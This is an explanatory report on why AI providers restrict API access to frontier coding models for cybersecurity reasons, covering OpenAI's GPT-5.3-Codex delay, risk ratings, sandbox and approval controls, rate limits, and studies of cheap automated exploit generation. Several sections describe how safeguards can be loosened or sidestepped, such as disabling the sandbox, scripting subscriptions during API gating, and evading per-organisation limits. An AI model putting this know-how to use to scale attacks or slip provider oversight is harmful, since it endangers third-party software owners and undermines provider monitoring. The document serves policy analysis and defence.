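# Automated cyberattacks through AI model APIs, and restricting API access as a safeguard

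## How API access came to be held back for cybersecurity reasons

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an AI model for programming. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it the same day, but software companies that wanted to build it into their own products had to wait because OpenAI did not yet offer it through its application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its output. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI classed the model as High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. About API access, it said only, "We are working to safely enable API access soon."

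API gating means delaying, limiting or attaching conditions to API access to a model, whether or not other channels are open. The cybersecurity concern is that AI models have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and an API lets an unattended program send a model thousands of requests at a time if the provider allows it.

### Models, agents and exploits

A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, including computer code. In a chat app, a person types to the model and reads its reply. In a coding agent, the model can also edit files and run commands. A person sets the goal, and the model works in a loop, checking each result before taking the next step. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which subscribers can use through an app, a command line, a code editor extension or the web. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the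 document on testing and safeguards released with the model, the agent by default has no network access and cannot change files outside the user's project, though users can loosen both limits.

An API is a more basic interface. OpenAI (2020) described its own as "text in, text out" when introducing it. The customer's program sends text, the model returns a continuation, and whoever wrote the program decides what happens between requests.

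A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses such a flaw to do something the system's owner did not allow, such as copying a customer database. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. People who defend systems also look for vulnerabilities as part of their daily work, so many requests are hard to judge from their wording. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a programme for identified security workers, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to repair the code or an intruder who has stolen it.

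### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI grades its models under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a set of rules about capabilities that could lead to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Under OpenAI's definition, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets (systems with some real protection) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in actual operations. OpenAI's concern at this level is mostly that familiar kinds of attack will become cheaper to run and more numerous, which may tip the balance between attackers and defenders.

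A model reaches the Critical level if, with tools and without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened systems that the real world depends on, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI used nearly the same words in 2026, while it was assessing a newer model for this level. It rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

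OpenAI may release a model rated High once it has safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard. For a model rated Critical, the 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough.

OpenAI's wording of the High threshold has varied. In December 2025 it described High models as able to develop working zero-day exploits remotely against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. This description emphasizes skill more than scale, and "help" is a looser test than "automate". OpenAI also said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

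Two months later one possibly had. OpenAI did not claim to know. In the system card it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex met the High threshold and was treating it as High because it could not rule the possibility out. (Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less guarded in a post on X, where he called it the company's first model that "hits" High.)

OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack end to end in pursuit of a goal, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. It assigned a test to each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first of its models to pass all three thresholds.

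Most of the visible improvement came from one of those tests. In the Cyber Range, a set of emulated networks where the model must chain several steps into a complete operation, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. One success in sixteen tries counted as a pass, which is generous, although an attacker may also need only one success. On CVE-Bench, where the model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications, the score rose from 87% to 90%. That is a small gain, given that OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency and had denied GPT-5.2-Codex the High rating for lacking it. The system card reports no material change on professional-level hacking puzzles.

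OpenAI acknowledged that its emulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an intrusion, and it regards good results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Outside testers had mixed results. Irregular, a security company, gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the model to find previously unknown bugs in real software. This evidence seems enough to defend a precautionary rating, but not a confident one.

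### The reasons OpenAI gave for the delay

OpenAI wanted safeguards before any release because of the rating, but the rating alone does not explain why the API should come later than the rest. OpenAI wrote very little about this in February.

The explanation that the API would allow the model "to be automated at scale" comes from Sharon Goldman's (2026) Fortune report, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, which does not attribute those words to the company. It is a fair inference, because OpenAI's definition of High is about scaling and an API is the obvious way to scale. However, OpenAI's launch post does not give such a specific reason.

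The system card suggests that OpenAI may also have held back API access because it is harder to tell who is sending requests through an API. OpenAI gave logged-in users the model's advanced cyber capabilities by default, kept a running tally of risky behaviour on each account, and required people who often did high-risk security work to verify their identity. These measures work best when each account belongs to one person. An API account may belong to a company whose app serves many people, and if one of them misuses the model, banning the account cuts off all the others. For the coming API launch, OpenAI therefore planned a safety identifier, a code that such a customer can attach to each request so that OpenAI can tell the customer's users apart. Identifying users is a separate problem from limiting how many requests a program can send, and it needs a different remedy because a cap on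 requests does not show who sent them.

The model was also available outside OpenAI's own products during the delay. On 9 February, Microsoft's GitHub (2026) announced GPT-5.3-Codex for its coding assistant, Copilot, in code editors, on phones and on the command line. Only customers who wanted general API access for their own software had to wait.

OpenAI next held back API access on 23 April 2026, when it released GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, to paying users of ChatGPT and Codex. This time it gave a reason in the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026): "API deployments require different safeguards". It added that it was working with partners and customers on the safety and security requirements for "serving it at scale". One day later GPT-5.5 was available on the API, and OpenAI had updated the system card to describe the additional safeguards.

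OpenAI does mention scale here, but it is referring to running a large service and does not say that someone might automate attacks with it. The published prices give an idea of the volumes involved. OpenAI charged API customers $5 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $30 per million received, and half as much for work submitted in batches.

OpenAI did not name cybersecurity in that sentence either. Cybersecurity is the likelier main reason for the different safeguards, though they may have been partly for biology and chemistry, where OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 as High. OpenAI gave cybersecurity a long passage of its own in the post, announcing tighter controls on sensitive cyber requests and stricter automatic filters that it expected some users to find "annoying initially". It also wrote there that GPT-5.5 was a step up from GPT-5.4 in cyber capability but had not reached Critical.

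### Earlier decisions about the API

OpenAI had been choosing between channels on safety grounds for years before this, and at the start the API was the safer choice.

In 2019, OpenAI feared that people might use GPT-2, its model that could write coherent paragraphs, for things like phishing emails. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. After seeing no significant misuse, it released the full weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could run GPT-2 on their own machines.

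GPT-3, a much more capable model, followed in 2020, and this time OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through its first API. It gave three reasons. The income would pay for research, few organisations could have run such large models themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily through an API, where it could end a customer's access, than after a release it could not take back. Only the last reason concerned misuse, so the API was not purely a safety measure, but OpenAI did control how it was used. It began with a private test group and reviewed each application before it could go live.

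Even then, OpenAI considered open-ended applications, which let people easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt, "especially susceptible to misuse". It listed having a human in the loop among the features that could make an application safer. The company was worried about spam, harassment and disinformation. Two years later, it reported that misuse of its models through the API had often taken different forms from those it had feared most.

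When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for views on models with published weights, OpenAI (2024) described how state-linked hackers had used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with their operations. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected and disrupted them. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without using its servers. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells access, but the technical point is sound.

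In the same document, OpenAI outlined something like what happened in 2026. If a model was found to pose severe risks, it wrote, the developer might warn operators of important infrastructure or limit "API deployment" to give society time to prepare. It compared this to how security researchers customarily keep a new vulnerability quiet until those responsible have had time to fix it.

In February 2025 OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds, but did not release the underlying model on the API. People might cite this as the first real case of API access being held back for cybersecurity reasons, but it is a weak example because the accompanying paper seemed to attribute the decision to persuasion, the risk that models might change people's beliefs on a large scale. According to All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing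 Deep Research via API*, a secondhand account that quotes the original sentence, OpenAI was reconsidering its approach to persuasion and meanwhile would deploy the model "in ChatGPT, and not the API".

OpenAI soon retracted this explanation. According to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn’t bringing deep research to its API just yet*, OpenAI said the wording was incorrect and its persuasion research was unrelated to its API decision. The persuasion section of OpenAI's current *Deep Research System Card* (2025) does not mention the API. It still argues that the model was too slow and expensive, and its usage limits too low, to suit a mass persuasion campaign. OpenAI later made deep research models available through the API, as The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports. Because of the retraction, the episode is not a settled precedent for restricting API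 access on safety grounds.

Between 2020 and 2026, the API went from being the cautious option to being the channel that OpenAI opened last. The technology of sending text to a server and getting text back had not changed much, but OpenAI was comparing it with something else. An API gives a developer much more control than publishing weights, because a developer that publishes weights cannot see what people do with them or take them back. But it gives OpenAI less control than a chat app or Codex, where OpenAI also builds the software around the model and usually deals with a person who has logged in. Calling API access "safe" or "dangerous" is therefore incomplete without saying what it is being compared with.

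There are four main views on what a provider should restrict. Some would restrict the API first, because the harm one attacker can do grows with the number of requests a program can send. Others would let users who have identified themselves use the API, including for security work, and monitor what they do with it. A stricter view is that the most capable cyber models should not be generally released at all, whether through the API, chat apps or coding agents. Sceptics argue that access limits stop few attackers, because attackers can use other models, and that the limits slow down the people who repair software.

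## What a provider controls in a chat app, a coding agent and an API

All four views assume that a provider can restrict one channel without restricting another. How well that works depends on who wrote the software between the user and the model. The provider writes most of it in a first-party product (an application that the model's developer builds and runs itself), but customers write nearly all of it when they use the API.

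### One request through each channel

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants a model to check the shop's login code for flaws and repair them.

If she uses a chat app, she pastes the code into a text box. The provider has already written the system instructions, the standing text the model receives before anything a user types, and has chosen the model's tools, such as web search. The model replies with a list of flaws and some corrected code. The shop doesn't change until she copies the corrected code across. She also has to paste in each additional program she wants to check.

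A coding agent can work on a user's whole project. With OpenAI's Codex, the user can choose where the agent's commands run. In Codex cloud, OpenAI copies the project into a container (a sealed-off environment on its own servers), where the model edits and tests the code. If the user runs Codex on a laptop, the commands run on the laptop, but the model still runs on OpenAI's servers. In both cases, OpenAI wrote the harness, the software that gives the model its task, runs its commands and returns the results.

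On the API, the company writes its own harness, the program that sends the model code and instructions. The model may respond with a request to use a tool, for example to run a test, and the harness controls whether the tool runs, on which machine and with what internet access. If the company has 5,000 programs to check, the same harness can check them all unattended, within the provider's limits.

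The table shows who decides what. It uses Codex as the example of a coding agent, though other companies' agents may have different defaults.

| | Chat app | Codex in the cloud | Codex on the user's machine | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Provider | OpenAI, with additions from the user | OpenAI, with additions from the user | Customer |
| Tools | Provider | OpenAI, plus software the user installs during setup | OpenAI, plus programs on the machine and apps the user connects | Customer |
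| Where commands run | Provider's servers, if the app runs commands at all | OpenAI's container | User's machine, in a sandbox by default | Wherever the customer chooses |
| Network access | Provider | Off by default while the agent works; the user can open it | Off by default; the user can open it | Customer |
| Human approval | User reads each reply and acts on it | User reviews the finished changes | User approves steps outside the sandbox, delegates this to a second agent or switches it off | Customer, if anyone |
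| Parallel sessions | User, within the plan's limits | User, within the plan's limits | User or a script, within the plan's limits | Customer's program, up to the rate limit |
| Rate limit | Provider, per account | OpenAI, per account | OpenAI, per account, or per organisation with an API key | Provider, per organisation or project |
| Payment | Free or by subscription | Subscription | Subscription or API billing | By the token, usually under a spending cap |

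### The Codex sandbox

A sandbox is a set of limits on what a running program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex cloud works in two phases. During setup, the container can download the software libraries the project needs from the internet, and it holds any passwords or keys the user has supplied for setup. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent works offline by default.

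The user can change that default for each environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes the choices, which range from no access, through a list of approved sites, to the whole internet. The user can also allow only web requests that fetch information, and block those that send or delete it. When OpenAI first launched Codex cloud, the agent had no internet access while it worked. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it relaxed this because users said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves. An agent may need internet access, for example, to download a library that the user forgot to install.

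When Codex runs on the user's own machine, the operating system, not an OpenAI container, enforces the default limits on network and file access. The user can switch off the sandbox and the approval prompts together. OpenAI marks this setting "not recommended", but specialists use it. The security company Irregular ran Codex this way when it tested GPT-5.3-Codex, so that the model could work without stopping.

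The sandbox mostly protects the user. OpenAI keeps the internet off to guard against prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file that the agent reads), leaks of code or passwords, malicious software and licensing problems, all of which can affect users who mean well. Someone who wants to attack a third party can change the settings, so the sandbox is a weak barrier to deliberate misuse, especially on the user's own machine. OpenAI has somewhat more control in the cloud, where the commands run on its computers and it could in principle cut a connection.

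OpenAI still has other controls when Codex runs locally. It has trained the model to refuse some requests, and its conversation monitor, a set of automated classifiers, scans the prompts, tool calls and outputs that pass between the user's machine and OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also built the harness, so it knows what a normal Codex session looks like, which should make unusual ones easier to recognise.

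### Who approves an action

By default, Codex asks the user before it edits files outside the project or runs a command that needs the network. It acts inside the sandbox without asking. The user can have a second AI agent review these requests instead. This reviewer looks for signs that the first agent is sending data out, searching for passwords, weakening security settings or taking destructive actions. It refuses the most dangerous actions outright and allows a high-risk action only if the user has given enough authority for it. If the review does not complete, the action does not run.

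OpenAI built this reviewer partly for productivity, arguing that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to ask permission. That is reasonable, but it means no one should assume that a person is watching each step a coding agent takes, since the person may have approved only the goal.

The API has no approval step unless the customer builds one. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells customers whose systems can take sensitive security actions to check every proposed tool call against the agreed scope of the work. They should refuse unauthorised actions, hold doubtful ones for a person to decide, set their own limits on files and network access, keep logs, and stop if the check is unavailable. Customers must do all of this themselves because OpenAI's approval of a customer for security work "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope".

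OpenAI also says there that its API safeguards "differ from those used in Codex". On the API, it monitors traffic for signs of suspicious cyber activity and may suspend access when the signs pass certain thresholds. It treats Codex's sandbox and the customer's own tool checks as separate matters. A customer can therefore build a stricter harness than Codex or, through carelessness or hostile intent, one with no checks. OpenAI cannot directly tell which kind a customer has built, because the harness runs on the customer's computers and OpenAI sees only the requests it produces.

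### Users the provider never meets

An API customer is often a company with customers of its own. For example, a company might sell a code-checking tool to 20,000 programmers, who create accounts with it and pay it. The company forwards their requests to the model under its own API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer. The model's provider has a contract only with the company and bills only the company, so it never sees the programmers' names or payment cards.

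OpenAI sets its rate limits at the organisation and project level, "not user level". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets them for organisations, and Google sets them for projects. If one of the 20,000 programmers sends ten times as many requests as the others, the company's total barely rises, so the provider's limit does not stop him, though the company's own limit might.

OpenAI recommends that its customers cap how much each user can do in a day, week or month, and block or review anyone who goes over. It also urges caution about giving end users bulk processing or programmatic access (the ability to send requests from their own software), and suggests that companies "consider only enabling these for trusted customers". The provider faces much the same choice with its own API, but here the decision is left to thousands of companies that have less information about AI misuse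 and less time to spend on it. Safety identifiers also depend on these companies, because they help only if the customer attaches them.

In a first-party product, the provider handles the user's account, payment and conversation directly. Users can still lie about who they are or share a login, but the provider can at least warn or ban one account without affecting others.

### How much work the limits allow

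Rate limits cap the number of requests and tokens per minute, and spending limits cap the bill. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI structure these limits in similar ways. The Anthropic and Google figures below come from Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Google's page for its Gemini models. The figures for OpenAI's spending caps come from OpenAI's *Rate limits* as it stood in September 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced the tiers behind those caps.

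| | Limits apply to | How a customer moves up | Spending caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation and project | Total credit purchases | $100 to $200,000 a month (September 2026) |
| Anthropic | Organisation | Usage history and account standing | $500 to $200,000 a month; no cap for customers with their own arrangement |
| Google | Project | Total Google Cloud spending and days since first payment | $250 to $100,000 or more |

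The per-minute limits are generous. Anthropic's published limits for its Claude Opus 5.5 model start at 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute and rise to 13,000 requests and 2 million tokens, though new organisations may start lower. Customers who can wait for answers can also submit requests in batches of up to 100,000. Someone typing one request a minute for eight hours a day would need about 200 working days to send that many.

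The spending caps usually stop a customer sooner. Google limits some of its newest paying customers to $10 of use in any ten minutes and $250 in total. A program spending at the maximum rate would reach the total cap in a little over four hours. But the caps rise quickly for customers who pay. In September, OpenAI's top tier required $1,000 in total payments and had a monthly limit of $200,000, enough to buy more than 6 billion output tokens at GPT-5.5's launch price.

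A customer reaches Google's second paid tier three days after its first successful payment if it has paid $100, and the third after thirty days if it has paid $1,000. Anthropic limits how fast a customer's use of a model can grow from one minute to the next, and says its low starting limits for new organisations are part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. OpenAI may also slow down customers whose traffic rises too suddenly.

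Rate limits do not distinguish an attack from a large but innocent job. OpenAI says it uses them to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and keep its servers from overloading. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to disrupt the service. Such limits help against a new customer who tries to send many requests in the first hour, but they do little against an established customer with a large allowance or an attack that needs only a few hundred requests.

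### The restrictions on offer and who bears the cost

The bluntest way to restrict an API is to delay its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Existing products keep working because customers can stay on the older model, but a delay holds back any company whose product depends on having the best model. Such a company may also compete with the provider. In February 2026, OpenAI supplied GPT-5.3-Codex to its own coding agent and some outside products, including GitHub's, before it opened general API access. The delay may have been prudent, but it also favoured OpenAI's own product and its chosen partners over the companies that had to wait.

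Rate and spending limits let customers use a model, but only at low volume. They have little effect on most customers, but they can hamper the defenders whose volume of use most resembles an attacker's, such as a security team that wants to scan all of a large company's code in a weekend. The team can ask for a higher limit, but that takes time and the team has to explain why it needs one.

A provider can also be more selective about who gets access. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a process for security teams in which OpenAI has the business verified and approves it for particular models, and the business's administrators then turn on the extra access for individual projects. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model that OpenAI rates Critical, the customer must by default also supply an allowlist of the network addresses from which OpenAI will accept its requests. This should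 make a stolen API key much less useful to a thief working from any other address.

These conditions are easier to meet for a large company with a fixed office network and an administrator to handle the forms than for a freelance security researcher. OpenAI also bars customers from using this access in products for their own clients, which keeps out the unknown end users described above but stops security firms from building services on it.

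Suspension is the restriction most likely to break another company's product. If OpenAI detects enough suspicious activity in an organisation's traffic, and the organisation has not distinguished between its users in its requests, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation from the model, so that all its requests return an error. In the example above, 20,000 programmers could lose their tool because of what one of them typed. OpenAI says it may sometimes flag legitimate security work because it is still calibrating the system, and customers can appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

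In a chat app or coding agent, the provider has less restrictive options. The simplest is to require a login, which is almost no trouble for honest users. Requiring a paid plan leaves a payment record and makes it more expensive to open accounts in bulk, but it excludes people who cannot pay. Approval prompts take time and attention, and users who get too many may switch them off.

In early 2026, OpenAI also used automated monitors to reroute high-risk Codex traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but acknowledged that some of the rerouted work would be legitimate or unrelated to security. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity.

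A programmer who does not know she has been rerouted may blame the model, or herself, for a poor answer. At first, only a test version of the command-line Codex displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised notices in the other versions within days. OpenAI also initially applied the checks to whole accounts, so a flagged user could lose the better model for ordinary work too. It planned to switch to judging individual requests in most cases.

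A restriction on a first-party product generally affects the provider's own users, who can see who imposed it and complain. A restriction on the API also affects people who pay another company for a tool built on it. They may never have heard of the provider, and only notice that the tool has stopped working or fallen behind.

### Coding agents that run without a person

A coding agent's goal can come from a script instead of a person. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* describes how to run Codex from other programs, including build pipelines, which automatically test and assemble software each time a programmer changes it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a failed test starts Codex without anyone needing to be at a keyboard. Codex then finds the cause, writes a small repair and submits it for a programmer to review.

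OpenAI presents this as a normal use of the product. When Codex runs this way, it can only read files by default, and whoever sets up the script chooses any wider permissions in advance. The script can collect the results in a form that other software can process, and it can resume an earlier session with a new instruction. OpenAI also offers the *Codex GitHub Action*, a component for running Codex in pipelines on GitHub, and its documentation index, *Codex*, lists a feature for scheduling recurring tasks. In its advice to approved security teams on where to start, OpenAI calls the command-line version of Codex "the scaled-automation path", for teams that already have a pipeline they trust.

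Anthropic similarly lets customers run Claude Code, its coding agent, from scripts or use its tools and working loop as a package inside their own programs. Attackers have also automated coding agents, most notably in an espionage campaign run with Claude Code.

Whether closing the API stops this kind of automation depends on how the script signs in to Codex, which accepts either an API key or a ChatGPT account. With an API key, the script can use only the models available through the API. With a ChatGPT account, it draws on the user's subscription and can presumably use any model the subscription includes. OpenAI recommends API keys for most automation because they are easier to manage, but it also documents ChatGPT sign-in for companies and users who need it. If ChatGPT sign-in worked in February 2026 as OpenAI described it in June, a subscriber could have used GPT-5.3-Codex in a pipeline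 while the model was still unavailable through the API.

The subscriber would still have had less freedom than an API customer. Codex would have come with OpenAI's instructions and OpenAI's loop, under a personal account and within the limits of a ChatGPT plan. The subscriber could not have sent batches of requests at half price or easily built a product for thousands of other people. So closing the API removes the largest and most flexible kinds of automation. It leaves a smaller kind, where the provider knows the account and built the harness, that may be enough for some attacks.

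Payment does not cleanly separate the two channels either, since some Anthropic subscriptions include monthly API credits. A provider that wanted to restrict automation in any channel would have to look at how people use a product as well as which product they use. Anthropic announced in *Run Claude Code programmatically* that from 15 June 2026 scripted use of Claude Code on a subscription would draw on a separate monthly credit. It did not present this as a safety measure, and the motive may have been purely commercial. But a provider that can meter scripted use separately could probably also restrict it without restricting interactive use.

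## The case for restricting the API first: volume multiplies harm

The case for restricting the API first depends on the volume of attacks, since a model is usually no more skilled on the API than in a chat app. Automation determines how many attempts an attacker makes, against how many targets, and at what cost, while the model's capability determines what each attempt can do. A model that succeeds once in fifty tries is of little use to a thief who has to set up every try by hand, but if his program can make 10,000 tries through the API, he can expect about 200 successes from the same model.

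The expected harm is roughly the number of targets, times the chance of success against each, times the damage from each success. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests lowers the chance of success, but many security requests are dual-use, meaning they serve both defenders and attackers, so refusals also hinder repairs. Restricting the API instead lowers the number of targets, because attackers lose the easiest way to go after thousands of companies at once. Programmers can still check their own login code in a chat app or coding agent.

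### How volume helps an attacker

The simplest way for an attacker to increase volume is to run sessions in parallel. A customer's program can start hundreds at once, each working on a different target, and needs only an account with high enough rate and spending limits. To do as much by hand, a criminal group would have to hire, pay and trust hundreds of skilled people.

An attacker can also try the same target repeatedly. A model's output varies from run to run, so a second attempt may take a path that the first one missed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, that chance is about 40% for ten attempts and about 95% for sixty.

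Sixty more attempts would add less than five points, so the attacker eventually does better to move on to another target. Attacking twice as many similar targets, by contrast, doubles the expected number of successes. A limit on volume should therefore protect the public at large more than it protects one company that an attacker is determined to get into.

The attacker can let a single run continue for longer instead of starting again. The model can then read more of the target's code, test more ideas and recover from its mistakes. A longer run needs a larger computing budget, which testers usually measure in tokens.

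Finally, automation lowers the cost of trying each target. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth V to the attacker, the attack pays on average when p × V > c. An attack that rarely succeeds can therefore still be profitable if each attempt is cheap enough.

### An invented example

Suppose a criminal group has a list of 10,000 small businesses. (These figures are invented.) Each attack has a 2% chance of success and brings in $1,000 if it succeeds, so the average target is worth $20. If the group spends $200 on skilled labour per target, it spends $2 million to collect $200,000. If it instead spends $5 on computing per target, it spends $50,000 to collect the same $200,000, for a profit of $150,000.

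Time is a separate obstacle. One person spending 20 minutes per target, eight hours a day, would take about 417 days to get through the list. At $60 an hour, he would cost $20 per target, so the group would break even, but it would wait more than a year for its money, and many of the businesses would have updated their software by then. A program running 500 parallel sessions would finish in 20 hours, even if each session took an hour per target, three times as long as the person.

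### Small targets that become worth attacking

Until recently, having few users gave software some protection from attack. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) explain why in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, using a simple model in which the value of an attack to a profit-seeking attacker is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. An application with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. So attackers have concentrated on popular software, where they can spread the cost over many victims, or on a few targets valuable enough to justify a lot of individual effort.

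Carlini and colleagues expect language models to weaken this trade-off between breadth and depth. Models make it cheaper to look for flaws in software that nobody has bothered to examine. They can also read what is on each victim's computer and suggest what that person would pay to protect, which used to take too much human time to do for every victim.

To test the first idea, the researchers picked 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the source code and report any flaws. The model flagged 54 extensions. They checked each report by hand and confirmed 19 flaws, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or about $14 per real flaw and $90 per serious one.

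The researchers judged that attackers could not yet profit from this. Companies with millions of users were paying an average of about $500 for reports of a similar kind of flaw, and a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users would be worth much less. But the calculation depends on the price of tokens, which had been falling fast. A later, smaller OpenAI model was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in a collection of emails, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. The flaws may also go unfixed for a long time. When the researchers wrote to the developers of the vulnerable extensions, only one replied and fixed the problem.

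The paper, which dates from May 2025, describes language models as not good at finding new flaws in popular software, but that has since changed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's model found in a widely used database and in current mobile phones. The argument about small targets still holds, but it now applies to popular software too.

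### Attempts and computing budgets in the laboratory

OpenAI's Cyber Range measures the effect of repetition as well as skill, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of sixteen tries. A model with a 5% chance of success per try would pass 56% of the time, and a model with a 10% chance would pass 81% of the time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore produce a large gain in the score, like the rise from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The score then fell to 73% for GPT-5.4 before rising to 93% for GPT-5.5.

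On CVE-Bench, by contrast, which tests models on flaws in web applications, OpenAI ran 34 of the challenges and measured the average success rate of a single attempt. The model was not given the applications' source code. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time. If attempts were independent, a second would raise the chance of success to 99%, and further attempts would add little.

OpenAI tests how consistently a model succeeds, partly because some defences rely on detecting large numbers of attempts, and a consistent model makes fewer. Capping attempts per target does little against a model that nearly always succeeds on the first attempt, which weakens one part of the case for limiting volume. Capping the number of targets matters more, because such a model makes each additional target worth more to the attacker.

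The clearest evidence on computing budgets comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In work with Irregular published in March 2026, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at its private cyber tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

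AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling of tokens. The attacker could also split the 50 million tokens into 25 separate attempts of 2 million each, which by the formula above would give a 72% chance of at least one success. The short attempts have this advantage over one long run only if they are independent and long enough to finish the job.

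Some tasks are too long to complete on a small token budget, however often the attacker tries. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. AISI also estimated the length of task, in human expert hours, that the leading models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about fourteen hours with 50 million.

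Newer models also made better use of large budgets than older ones did, which adds to the case for limits. In the original argument, capability is fixed and volume multiplies the harm, but in these tests capability depended partly on the budget. A provider that limits the budget for one long job may therefore also limit how hard a job the customer can do.

AISI's results on The Last Ones show how quickly success per attempt can change.

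| Model | Attempts that completed The Last Ones |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and the earlier OpenAI models come from the system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and the highest of the GPT-5.5 results. The GPT-5.5 results differ, which suggests that ten attempts are too few for a reliable estimate.

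The network was also an easy target, because it had no active defenders and the model started with access to it. OpenAI reports that AISI judged from the combined results for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. Such networks are very different from a bank's, but many of the 10,000 small businesses in the example may have similar ones.

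### What an exploit costs

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, which describes an experiment with agents he built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He asked the agents to write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. He reports that they produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios with various protections and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

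A run with Opus 4.5 that used its full allowance of 30 million tokens cost about $30. On the hardest task, GPT-5.2 took a little over three hours and $50, or about $150 counting the other agents working on it at the same time. As the tasks got harder, Heelan could still get solutions by using more tokens, and he reached his budget limit before the models stopped making progress. He concluded that people should prepare for a time when a group's ability to break into systems depends on how many tokens it can use rather than how many hackers it employs. He wanted AI companies and government institutes to use billions of tokens attacking real, hard targets and to publish what they found, but he did not recommend restricting APIs.

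QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan notes that his result does not prove that models can exploit those engines. It does show that an exploit for a real but small program can cost less than an hour of a specialist's time.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a research programme at Anthropic, came closest to measuring whether p × V exceeds c. They studied smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so the flaw's value is easy to estimate. In October 2025 they ran agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against simulated copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new exploitable flaws, worth $3,694 together.

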